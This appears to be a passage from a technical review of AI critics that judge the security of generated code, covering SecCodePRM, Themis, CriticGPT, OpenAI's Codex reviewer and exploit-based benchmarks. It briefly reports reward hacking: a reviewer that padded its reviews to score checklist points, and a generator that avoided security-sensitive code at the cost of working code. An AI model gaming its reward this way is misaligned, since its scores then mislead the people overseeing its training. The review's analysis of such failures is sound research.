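Here y_t is the correct label of step t, and s_1 to s_t are the steps read so far. If 7% of steps are vulnerable, a weight w of about 13 on those steps gives the two classes equal total influence. *SecCodePRM* does not state the weights used, and its printed formula puts w inside the logarithm, which may be only a misprint. Anyone who implemented that formula literally would train an unweighted critic, because log(w · P) equals log w + log P, and log w does not depend on the critic's prediction.

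To judge a whole function, SecCodePRM combines the margins into a weighted average R that emphasises the worst steps:

R = Σ w_i · r_i, where w_i = exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ)

These weights are separate from the class weights in the loss. The temperature τ controls how strongly the low margins dominate. Suppose that a function has four steps with margins of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Their plain average is 0.45, which looks fairly safe. At a temperature of 0.5, the calculation is:

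| Step | Margin r | exp(−r/0.5) | Weight | Weight × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 3.32 | 0.84 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The weighted score is about −0.38, so one bad step decides the result. At a temperature of 1 the score is close to zero, and at 0.1 it is −0.60, the same as the worst margin. At very high temperatures it approaches the plain average.

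In longer code, many good steps can outweigh one bad step. PreciseBugs examples average about 125 steps. If 124 steps have a margin of 0.8 and one has a margin of −0.6, the score at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.64, because the many small weights together exceed the one large weight. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the score to −0.46. A builder therefore has to choose a temperature that suits the length of the code, or use the lowest margin as the score. The paper gives a detection threshold of 0.5 but no temperature, so other teams cannot reproduce its verdicts from the formula alone.

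Emphasising the worst step can also penalise safe code. Suppose the download function builds the path, leaves a blank line, and then rejects any path outside the reports folder. The critic scores the step that builds the path before it has read the check. If that step gets a low margin, a high margin for the check can barely raise the combined score.

The formula in the paper's appendix for ranking candidate programs has the opposite sign, exp(r/τ), which gives the safest steps the most weight. With that formula, the four-step function scores 0.79 instead of −0.38. Finding flaws requires the version with the minus sign.

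### SecCodePRM's results on whole and partial code

The developers tested the critic on whole functions and files from three datasets and on partial code from four. For partial code, the critic gave a verdict at each step based only on the code up to that point. The table compares the critic's F1 score on each test with that of the best rival.

| Test set | Whole code: SecCodePRM | Whole code: best rival | Single steps: SecCodePRM | Single steps: best rival |
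|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 72% (four CWE types) | 70%, LLMxCPG | 50% | 26%, GPT-oss-120B |
| PrimeVul pairs | 97% | 63%, Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 56% | 21%, Llama 4 Scout |
| PreciseBugs | 59% | 48%, MSIVD | 90% | 17%, GPT-oss-120B |
| ReposVul | Not tested | Not tested | 24% | 0.5%, GPT-oss-120B |

LLMxCPG combines two 32-billion-parameter models with Joern, a program that maps how data and control move through code. On SVEN, SecCodePRM beats LLMxCPG by more in accuracy (72% to 60%) than in F1. But SVEN's test set has only 166 functions across nine CWE types, so the result for four of those types comes from a small sample.

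The breakdown of errors adds to the previous section's reasons to doubt the PrimeVul result. SecCodePRM flagged almost 94% of the vulnerable functions and none of the repaired ones. A critic can misjudge individual steps and still do well on whole functions, since one correctly flagged step is enough to flag the function. But having no false alarms is surprising given the critic's weaker results on SVEN and PreciseBugs.

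On PreciseBugs, the comparison depends on what share of the test examples are vulnerable, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its dataset table lists equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples, but its results give random guessing a precision of 20%, which implies that only a fifth are vulnerable. SecCodePRM's precision was 53% and its recall 67%. If a fifth of the examples were vulnerable, it would have wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones, which is respectable for files of this length. If half were vulnerable, it would have wrongly flagged 59% of the safe ones and would hardly be better than chance.

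MSIVD, the best competing system on PreciseBugs, combines a language model with a network that analyses the code's structure. If its developers used a different mix of examples, the 11-point difference in F1 does not show which system is better.

The developers justify their interest in partial code by arguing that human experts can recognise a vulnerability after reading 40 to 60% of the code. But their measurement seems to record where the labelled vulnerable lines end, so it does not test human reviewers.

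The results are weaker on single steps than on whole functions. On SVEN, the critic found 56% of the vulnerable steps, and 45% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy was 93%, slightly below the 94% that calling every step safe would have achieved.

The test compared SecCodePRM with general models that were asked about each step but had not been trained for this task. About 83% of Llama 4 Scout's answers on SVEN were invalid, so its result is a poor measure of its ability to find flaws. SecCodePRM also had an advantage because it had learned the labelling rule. A general model that flagged the line where unchecked input enters would lose points if the developer had fixed a later line. The doubled F1 on SVEN therefore shows that training helped on this task, but not that SecCodePRM understands vulnerabilities better than much larger models.

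The single-step F1 score for PreciseBugs is probably wrong. The paper's text gives it as 100%, but its table gives 90%, with an accuracy of 93.9%. Those two table figures are compatible only if at least 27% of the steps are vulnerable, and the dataset table puts the share at 1.8%. The same check finds no problem with the other three datasets.

*SecCodePRM* describes a flaw in a Kerberos password-change service. The vulnerable code checks incoming packets correctly but answers malformed ones with an error message. An attacker can forge the sender's address, so the service sends its replies to a third party, whose own service may treat them as new requests. The fix changes the destination of four jump instructions so that the service silently drops malformed packets. The code has no dangerous function for a static analyzer to look for, and SecCodePRM caught the flaw, which the baselines missed.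 Since the critic returns only numbers, nobody can tell whether it recognised the problem with forged addresses or reacted to some other feature of the code. This is also a single example that the developers selected.

### Learning from pairs without a verdict

A single critic can score generated code on safety and other qualities. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained a family of critics from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to score correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The user names one or more of these criteria in the instructions, and the critic returns a single number for a task and a proposed solution.

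Themis learns from more than 350,000 pairs of code versions, each with a preferred version. The main part of its training loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the safer version scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the model gives an 82% probability that the safer one is better. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Paul and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, but zero still does not separate safe code from unsafe code, because the better version in a pair can also be vulnerable. To block unsafe code with Themis, a team would have to find a threshold using its own labelled code.

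The 8-billion-parameter Themis critic preferred the more secure version in 93.3% of the security test pairs, where random choice would get 50%. The best earlier model, almost nine times as large, scored 78.3%, and the smallest Themis critic scored 87.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version scored highest, at 95.4%, but its lead over the largest version was only 8 of 991 pairs.

Training on the other criteria seems to help with security. A critic trained only on security pairs reached 87.3% accuracy, six points lower than the full version of the same size. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence that the criteria reinforce one another, but the full version was also trained on many more examples, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data. Changing the instructions had a smaller effect. Accuracy fell to 91.4% when they listed all five criteria instead of security alone.

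These results are weaker evidence that Themis can recognise vulnerabilities than the percentages suggest. About 78% of the security pairs are the old and new versions of a file from a GitHub commit. Several language models agreed that each commit was a security fix, but nobody confirmed this by attacking the code. Most of the security training pairs probably come from the same kind of source, although Paul and colleagues used earlier commits from different projects. A critic could therefore score well by recognising what a patch usually looks like, as the classifiers that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested had learned to do. The test also always gives Themis two versions to compare, which is easier than judging one function alone.

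### Choosing between the designs

| | SecCoderX critic | SecCodePRM | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per judgement | Reads the code and writes an analysis | Reads the code once | Reads the code once |
| Explanation | Written reasons | The position of low-scoring steps | None |
| Code required | A finished function | Any beginning of a function or file | A finished solution and its task |
| Main source of errors | GPT-4.1's explanations and commit labels | The lines that a developer changed in a fix | Language models' opinions about commits |

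The SecCoderX critic is probably the slowest of the three because it can write up to 4,096 tokens before its verdict. SecCodePRM and Themis don't need to generate any text, and SecCodePRM can produce all its margins in one reading of the code. No published test has timed all three on the same machine, so the size of the difference in speed is unknown. In its developers' tests, the SecCoderX critic was still faster and more accurate than static analyzers on comparable hardware.

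A critic that reasons in words before scoring does not necessarily score better. In the security test by Paul and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes its reasons and then a mark preferred the safer version in only 29% of pairs. They attribute such results partly to the coarseness of written marks. Coarse marks can produce ties, and if ties count as errors, that would explain how a model can do worse than chance. This coarseness is a problem when a builder wants to rank many similar programs, but it matters less when a yes or no is enough.

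Unlike many static analyzers, the three critics don't need code that compiles, but they do need enough context to detect the flaw. During GRPO, SecCoderX's critic accepted inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, too few for an average PreciseBugs file. SecCodePRM's training allowed 128,000 tokens, enough to include several related files. Only SecCodePRM was trained on unfinished code, so it best suits a builder who wants to interrupt a generator before it completes a function.

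Developers can notice an inherited error more easily with SecCoderX's critic, because they can compare each claim in its analysis with the code. A developer who did this would have found the false statement about the TensorFlow check. A wrong label in the training data of SecCodePRM or Themis affects only a number, so the developer has no claim to check.

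## Training a critic that writes a code review

A correct review can be worded in many ways, so a builder cannot train a critic just by comparing each output with a label. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this problem. OpenAI used it to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family intended to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a rater overlooks a bug, training therefore rewards ChatGPT for the buggy answer.

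### Learning from planted bugs

The training data came mostly from contractors who damaged working code on purpose. The procedure had six steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times, and the critic should miss the bug at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
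4. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside their own description. They also rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses another severe problem, invents a problem or complains about trivia.
5. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
6. The critic writes new critiques, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, the predecessor of GRPO, makes the kinds that the reward model scores highly more likely.

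For example, a contractor could take a safe version of the download function, which rejects any path outside the reports folder, and weaken the check to `path.startswith("/srv/reports")`. The function still appears to have a check, but it now accepts `/srv/reports-old/salaries.pdf`.

The planted bug gives the contractor a known error to grade critiques against. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but less so when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unmodified answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 did the grading in that comparison.

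McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. Anyone using this method to train a safety critic would therefore have to control the mix of planted flaws. If contractors seldom removed ownership checks, for example, the critic would probably learn not to mention missing ones.

### Trading missed bugs for invented ones

A longer review is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false complaint. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off after training with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search.

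Each CriticGPT comment begins with a quotation from the code. The search forces the critic to open a quotation, samples four possible continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic start another comment on each of those two, again with four continuations. After four rounds there are 28 candidate reviews, and the search returns the one with the highest value of:

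reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

The number λ is the amount each comment adds to a review's total score. Suppose one review has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.2, while another has four comments and a score of 0.9. At λ = 0.1 the shorter review has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3, but at λ = 0.2 the longer one does, 1.7 to 1.6. An operator can therefore get longer or shorter reviews by changing λ, without retraining the critic. OpenAI's usual setting produced four comments on average, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

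### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots these rates without giving the numbers, but judging by the scale of one chart, all the model critics caught between 60 and 90%. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the code with planted bugs.

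The test on natural bugs used code that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself. Its main results are preferences, with ties counted as half a win:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% |

Two different comparisons round to the widely quoted 63%. The paper's abstract uses the one with human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), uses the one with ChatGPT's. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals of two to three points either way. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. All three would still lie entirely above 50%, but the gap between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance.

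These percentages measure which critiques raters preferred, not how many bugs the critiques caught. A rater may prefer a critique because it finds the bug or because it contains fewer trivial complaints. Adding a human reviewer to CriticGPT mostly reduced false claims. Reviewers using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own.

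The natural bugs were ones that an earlier rater had noticed, so they were easier for people to spot than the planted bugs, and they were less severe. Neither test set would include a flaw that ChatGPT wrote and no rater noticed. The contractors who provided the human baseline had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they sometimes did not know the libraries involved, and OpenAI did not select them for security expertise.

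One published example resembles the download function. A user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside `/safedir`, and GPT-4 writes one that checks whether the path starts with that text. CriticGPT correctly points out that a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) would defeat the check. It recommends comparing the paths with `os.path.commonpath`, which fixes the first problem but does not follow symbolic links. CriticGPT also lists as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, which is hardly a vulnerability. A developer who accepted the whole review would fix one of the two real problems and might create new ones by allowing writes.

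The CriticGPT experiments also provide some evidence on whether a critic should write a review or return a score. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics that write reviews still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The two kinds of critic therefore seem to miss partly different bugs, which is a reason to use both. But the review-writing critics did not have to decide whether the code was clean, and the result doesn't include their false-alarm rate.

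Critiques made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. The contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. OpenAI had sampled ChatGPT many times to obtain correct solutions but sampled only one critique per solution, so more computing time for the critic might have helped.

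### A reviewer that can open the whole project

CriticGPT read short, self-contained answers. OpenAI's later reviewer works on pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These models run OpenAI's coding agent, which reuses the name of the 2021 Codex model. (The agent's separate Auto-review feature judges its actions, and a later section covers it.)

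The reviewer can run code and search the whole repository, where it may find evidence that a check is missing. OpenAI had people grade review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the repository and a way to run code helped it find more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

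OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its main reason was that developers bypass a noisy tool, and a tool that nobody uses catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an ordinary bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. If the comment instead concerns a vulnerability that would take 100 hours to deal with, and the other times stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

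OpenAI's formula can therefore favour recall over precision for severe vulnerabilities. But a reviewer that used the 0.5% threshold could make almost 200 wrong comments for each correct one, and developers would soon stop reading them. The formula leaves out this loss of trust unless the builder includes it in the cost of a false alarm. One compromise is to lower the threshold only for severe flaws. OpenAI lets a project's owners change the balance between precision and recall through written instructions in the repository.

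The preference for precision applies to reviews that people read. When automatic checks help train a generator, OpenAI prefers them to be over-sensitive, because their false alarms do not take up a developer's time.

### What the comment statistics leave out

OpenAI published these figures in December 2025:

- Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.
- In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.
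- More than 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.

OpenAI also has the reviewer check every pull request in its own repositories. These figures are good evidence that developers find many of the comments useful. They provide almost no evidence about the flaws the reviewer misses, because a missed flaw produces no comment. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each project could score very well on all three measures.

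The share of comments that developers act on is hard to compare between studies because each measures it differently. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide whether later activity on a pull request addressed each comment. By that measure, developers acted on 55% of the comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines 31,073 CodeRabbit reviews paired with developers' feedback and counts 36.4% as accepted and 56.3% as rejected. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) classes about 71% of comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful. But it mainly counts a comment as useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved, which GitHub lets people do without changing any code.

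Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that stayed unresolved. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues report that Codex had a precision of 67% and a recall of 34% in March and April 2026, compared with 55% and 50% for CodeRabbit. This fits OpenAI's stated preference, but they define recall unusually, as the share of issues fixed by developers after the review that the tool had mentioned. A vulnerability that both the tool and the developer overlooked therefore doesn't count as a miss. The tool's own comments also prompt some of the fixes, which tends to raise its recall.

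The same team tested 20 tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 issues. There were six issues that none of the tools found. The experts' list was also incomplete, since several tools independently raised 41 concerns that were not on it. Most of the team work at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two members work at Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools that the benchmark covers.

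OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. That would be better evidence about what the reviewer misses, but OpenAI gives no figure, and vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She sometimes dismissed a comment on her own old code, then needed an hour to discover that it was right. She also said that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe.

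The Codex reviewer and generator are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they might overlook the same flaws. OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing reviews of Codex-written and human-written code. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these figures only measure the comments the reviewer makes, so they would not reveal a kind of flaw that Codex writes and its reviewer never mentions.

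A second OpenAI test measured what share of known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of computing. The reviewer found a large share even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, but as computing decreased, its recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier reviewer missed.

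### Prompting critics instead of training them

A general model can also write reviews by following instructions, without being trained as a critic. *INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built at Salesforce. It uses two critics, one for safety and one for helpfulness (whether the code does what the user asked). Both use the same model as the generator and differ from it only in their instructions.

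After the generator writes a program, the safety critic comments on its risks and searches for relevant information on the web and in other sources. The helpfulness critic reads this comment and adds its own, also using search. The critics can send pieces of code to an interpreter and use the results. A language model then summarises their dialogue, and the generator revises the program. This first discussion happens before the program runs because running unsafe code can do damage, such as deleting files. Once the revised program has run, the critics discuss it again using its output or error messages.

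Le and colleagues tested INDICT on five benchmarks: the first two editions of CyberSecEval, CVS, HarmBench and CAMEL. They report gains of about 10 percentage points for all the models they tried. On a fifth of the first CyberSecEval, INDICT raised GPT-4o-mini's share of safe outputs from 78.2% to 90.9%. The best rival method, which also had the model criticise and revise its own work, reached 86.9%. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier.

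For the insecure-coding tasks, code counted as "safe" if a static detector with about 180 patterns found nothing. The critics may have removed real vulnerabilities, or only the code patterns that the detector recognises. Other tasks measured whether the model refused to help with attacks, so those gains are not evidence of its ability to find vulnerabilities.

Using two critics seems to have helped. In a test of the model CommandR without search tools, the safety score was 63.0% without critics, 73.6% with the safety critic alone and 81.8% with both critics. It is less clear whether the tools helped. In another test, adding them raised CommandR's score from 76.8% to 78.3%. But the 76.8% and 81.8% scores appear to come from the same setup, with both critics and no tools, so the difference between the two tests was 5 percentage points, larger than the 1.5-point gain from adding tools.

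Researchers still use prompting. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), for example, uses a mixture of prompts to find security issues and locate them in the code.

### Cheaper training data in 2025 and 2026

Paying contractors to plant bugs is expensive. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o instead. The method starts with an accepted pull request. GPT-4o reads a summary of the intended change and writes its own version of the code. It then compares that version with the accepted one and turns the differences into review comments. This produced about 45,000 examples, each limited to a change in a single file.

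The mistakes in this data should look more natural than planted bugs because GPT-4o made them while trying to write working code. But as with commit labels, a difference between versions is not always a mistake, and the accepted version may be vulnerable too. For example, if neither version of a download function checks who owns a report, comparing them won't reveal the missing check, and the reviewer gets no comment about it to learn from.

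After learning to imitate the comments, the Sphinx reviewers go through reinforcement learning. A language model turns the reference review into a checklist of separate points, such as "reject an empty file name", and the reward depends on how many of them the new review covers. Reviews much longer than the reference lose part of their reward. Without this penalty, the smaller reviewer covered almost as much of the checklist (25.4 against 25.7 out of 100), but its similarity to the reference reviews fell by nearly three quarters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect points by writing too much.

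| Reviewer | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 25.2 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 41.1 | Not available |

These checklist scores also give a little credit for making no comment on correct code. GPT-4o's lead is hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the flawed code and the checklists and judged the reviews. A reviewer based on the same model could score well partly by making the same choices. The test covers ordinary bugs and improvements, so it gives only indirect evidence about how well a reviewer finds vulnerabilities. *SecureReviewer* (2025) addresses security more directly by fine-tuning a model to identify vulnerabilities and propose fixes. The model also retrieves related material while writing, to reduce invented claims.

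Developers' responses to review comments are another source of training data. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of comments, one that a developer had acted on and one that a developer had ignored. Training raised its F1 by 3.3 points, and it scored 6 to 9 points higher than a model trained with the labels swapped, so the labels clearly contain some useful information. However, a critic trained on them learns what developers are willing to fix, and they include no examples of vulnerabilities that nobody mentioned.

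*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic and the generator together so that the critic keeps seeing the mistakes that the current generator makes. The critic writes a critique and a score between 0 and 1. Both models share one fixed language model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. The ground truth is whether the code passes hidden unit tests. A builder would have to add attacks to those tests before this method could teach a critic about path traversal.

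Builders also have to decide how much of the solution a review should contain. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 advise coding agents on 50 software problems. The agent using Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of them with detailed critiques and 26.8% with high-level guidance. But on 23 of the 50 problems, the agent given detailed critiques copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critic. The small critics trained in the same project give only high-level guidance, because an eight-billion-parameter model is unlikely to write correct fixes for a larger agent. A safety critic that supplies its own fix also has to judge code that it partly wrote. A second critic, or a test that attacks the repaired program, would be a more independent check.

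## Testing a critic: test sets, measures and worked arithmetic

Each critic in the last two sections came with its own kind of test. OpenAI asked contractors which review they preferred, SecCodePRM's developers counted correctly flagged steps, and Paul and colleagues checked which of two versions scored higher. None of these results tells a builder how often a critic will be wrong about the code of a particular generator. Finding that out takes a new test, with five steps:

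1. Decide what counts as evidence that code is unsafe, before running the critic.
2. Make sure that this evidence does not come from the source that labelled the training data.
3. Choose measures on which a useless critic scores badly.
4. Estimate the base rate in the code that the critic will judge in use.
5. Check a random sample of the results by hand.

### Kinds of ground truth, from weakest to strongest

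| Ground truth | What "unsafe" means | What "safe" means |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer output | The code matches a rule | No rule matched |
| Expert label | A reviewer believes there is a flaw | The reviewer found none |
| Vulnerable and fixed pair | A developer later changed this code for security | The developer repaired one known flaw |
| Exploit test | An attack worked | Every attack in the test failed |
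| Formal proof | Some input breaks a stated rule | No input breaks the rule, within the limits of the proof |

Analyzers can miss most of the flaws in a set of programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check by SecurityEval's developers, who found that CodeQL caught the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's samples in that early benchmark, while people caught it in 73.84%. The detector that comes with another benchmark, CyberSecEval, did better, with 79% recall against manual labels.

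*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how one CodeQL rule can both miss unsafe code and flag safe code. The rule looks for particular checks that are usually unsafe in programs that should accept only certain web addresses (CWE-20). It caught two unsafe versions of a program, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a safe one. Analyzers also perform poorly on incomplete code. CyberSecEval lists 1,916 samples as vulnerable, but its own analyzer still flags only 562 of them, because many are fragments with syntax errors or missing libraries.

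Experts can judge what code is meant to do, but they work slowly. *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of about 200 lines an hour for effective review. Avoiding expert review can narrow a test, however. In *Asleep at the Keyboard*, a benchmark from 2021, CodeQL could not judge 14 of the 54 scenarios, so the researchers inspected that code themselves. Vallez and colleagues wanted an automatic benchmark, so they dropped those 14 and could test only for flaws that CodeQL can recognise.

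Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code show that a developer thought the flaw worth repairing. They also reveal whether a critic reacts to the flaw or to the general subject of the code. But they rank above expert labels only if somebody has checked them. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) selected functions from recent security fixes by rules much like PrimeVul's. They then read a random sample of 60 functions and discarded 10 that did not contain the cause of the vulnerability.

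A successful attack is stronger evidence that code is flawed than a failed attack is that code is safe. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own tests in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*.

Formal proof can settle both cases. A verification program takes a rule, such as "never write past the end of an array", and searches mathematically for an input that breaks it. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that Tihanyi and colleagues checked 331,000 C programs from nine models this way and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. The method suits memory and arithmetic errors because the rules against them are the same for every program. For the download function, somebody could write the rule that every returned file must lie under `REPORTS`. But a verifier could prove that a visitor should not see a particular report only if the owner had written down who may see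 which reports.

### Attacking the code to label it

Exploit tests are probably the best choice for most builders, since they give strong evidence of a flaw without requiring a proof. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 short tasks covering 31 CWE types in five languages. Its security tests run the code and check its behavior. They measure running time to detect code that an attacker could stall, use a memory checker to detect illegal reads and writes, and inspect the database after an attempted SQL injection. Each task also includes a secure solution and an insecure one, to confirm that the tests distinguish between them.

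*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 larger tasks. In each, a model has to write the server side of a whole application, and the testers attack it from outside. On average, attacks succeeded against more than half of the working programs from each model, though these models date from early 2025 or before.

SecCodeBench-V2 has 98 cases, which Chen and colleagues took from real vulnerabilities inside Alibaba. If a solution does not work, the model gets the error messages and up to three chances to repair it. Only working code is then tested with attacks. Attacks do not reveal some flaws, because a program with a weak hash function, for example, behaves normally. For weak cryptography, hard-coded passwords and leaked information, an odd number of language models therefore vote on whether the code is secure, though voting cannot correct errors that the models share. These types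 of flaw seem to account for only about six of the 98 cases.

Wu and colleagues chose live attacks for their benchmark because manual review does not scale, people can fool a model that acts as a judge, and analyzers match patterns instead of observing behaviour.

All these benchmarks test generators, but a builder can turn one into a test for critics. The generator solves the tasks, and the builder removes the solutions that fail the functional tests and uses the attacks to label the rest as secure or vulnerable. The critic then judges the same code without seeing the results. Santos de Moura and colleagues have already done most of this work for CWEval. They collected 380,800 programs, 100 per task from each of 32 models, and list the code and its test results among the materials they provide. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because each task appears 3,200 times. A critic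 that misunderstands one task could be wrong thousands of times for the same reason, so the builder should calculate the error rates for each task and then average them.

### Testing the tests

Attack tests can be wrong too. A good way to check them, described in *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), is to run them on versions of the code for which the correct test result is known. The second column below shows what these versions might look like for the download function.

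| Version | Download function | Required result | Tasks that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The original code | Works, and the attack succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| Patched | Rejects paths outside `REPORTS` | Works, and the attack fails | 145 of 145 |
| Secure in another way | Looks up each report by number | Works, and the attack fails | 143 of 145 |
| Refuses everything | Always returns an error | Fails the functional tests | 145 of 145 |

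The last row was perfect only after the developers strengthened the functional tests of six tasks. Before that, a program that refused every request could have counted as secure in those six. The third row matters most for a critic. In two tasks, a secure solution that differed from the historical fix did not give the required result, so the benchmark would have mislabelled it or thrown it out.

An attack can also fail because it takes the wrong form. A function that removes `../` from file names will stop the plain attack but may let through the same characters in URL-encoded form. *A.S.E 2.0* therefore adds three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks.

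Writing attacks takes expert time, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses a language model instead. The model writes an attack, runs it against several solutions, and examines the logs to decide whether the outcome was correct. If it was not, the model revises the attack or the solution. This saves expert time, but the model writes no attack for a flaw it fails to identify. That is a reason for caution when testing a critic derived from the same model, which could overlook the same flaw.

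### Safety and function on the same code

Code that does nothing is very hard to attack. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, ran three older models on programming-contest problems and checked the results for security mainly with Bandit:

| Model | "Clean" | Passed all functional tests | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 7.6% | 48.9% |
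| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

StarCoder2 looks the safest but is the least useful. At least 79.5% of its answers were both "clean" and not valid Python. Bandit cannot analyse a file it cannot parse, so it probably reported nothing for most of these. Contest problems also give a model few opportunities to write a vulnerability. When Sijwali and Saha trained a generator with Bandit's findings as part of the reward, Bandit found nothing in any of the test outputs, so the security score did not distinguish one version of the generator from another.

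Vallez and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting vulnerabilities only in programs with valid syntax. Functional tests are better, because a program with valid syntax can still fail to do what it was meant to do.

Measuring function and safety on separate tasks also hides the problem. SafeCoder, a method for training generators to write secure code, had appeared to improve security without making the code work less often. Peng and colleagues tested it on CWEval with CodeLlama-7B. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the working programs, the secure share rose only from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

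In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) cite a similar drop for SVEN, a method for steering generators that shares its name with the dataset. The method's security rate fell from 71.91% to 29.14% when the code also had to pass functional tests.

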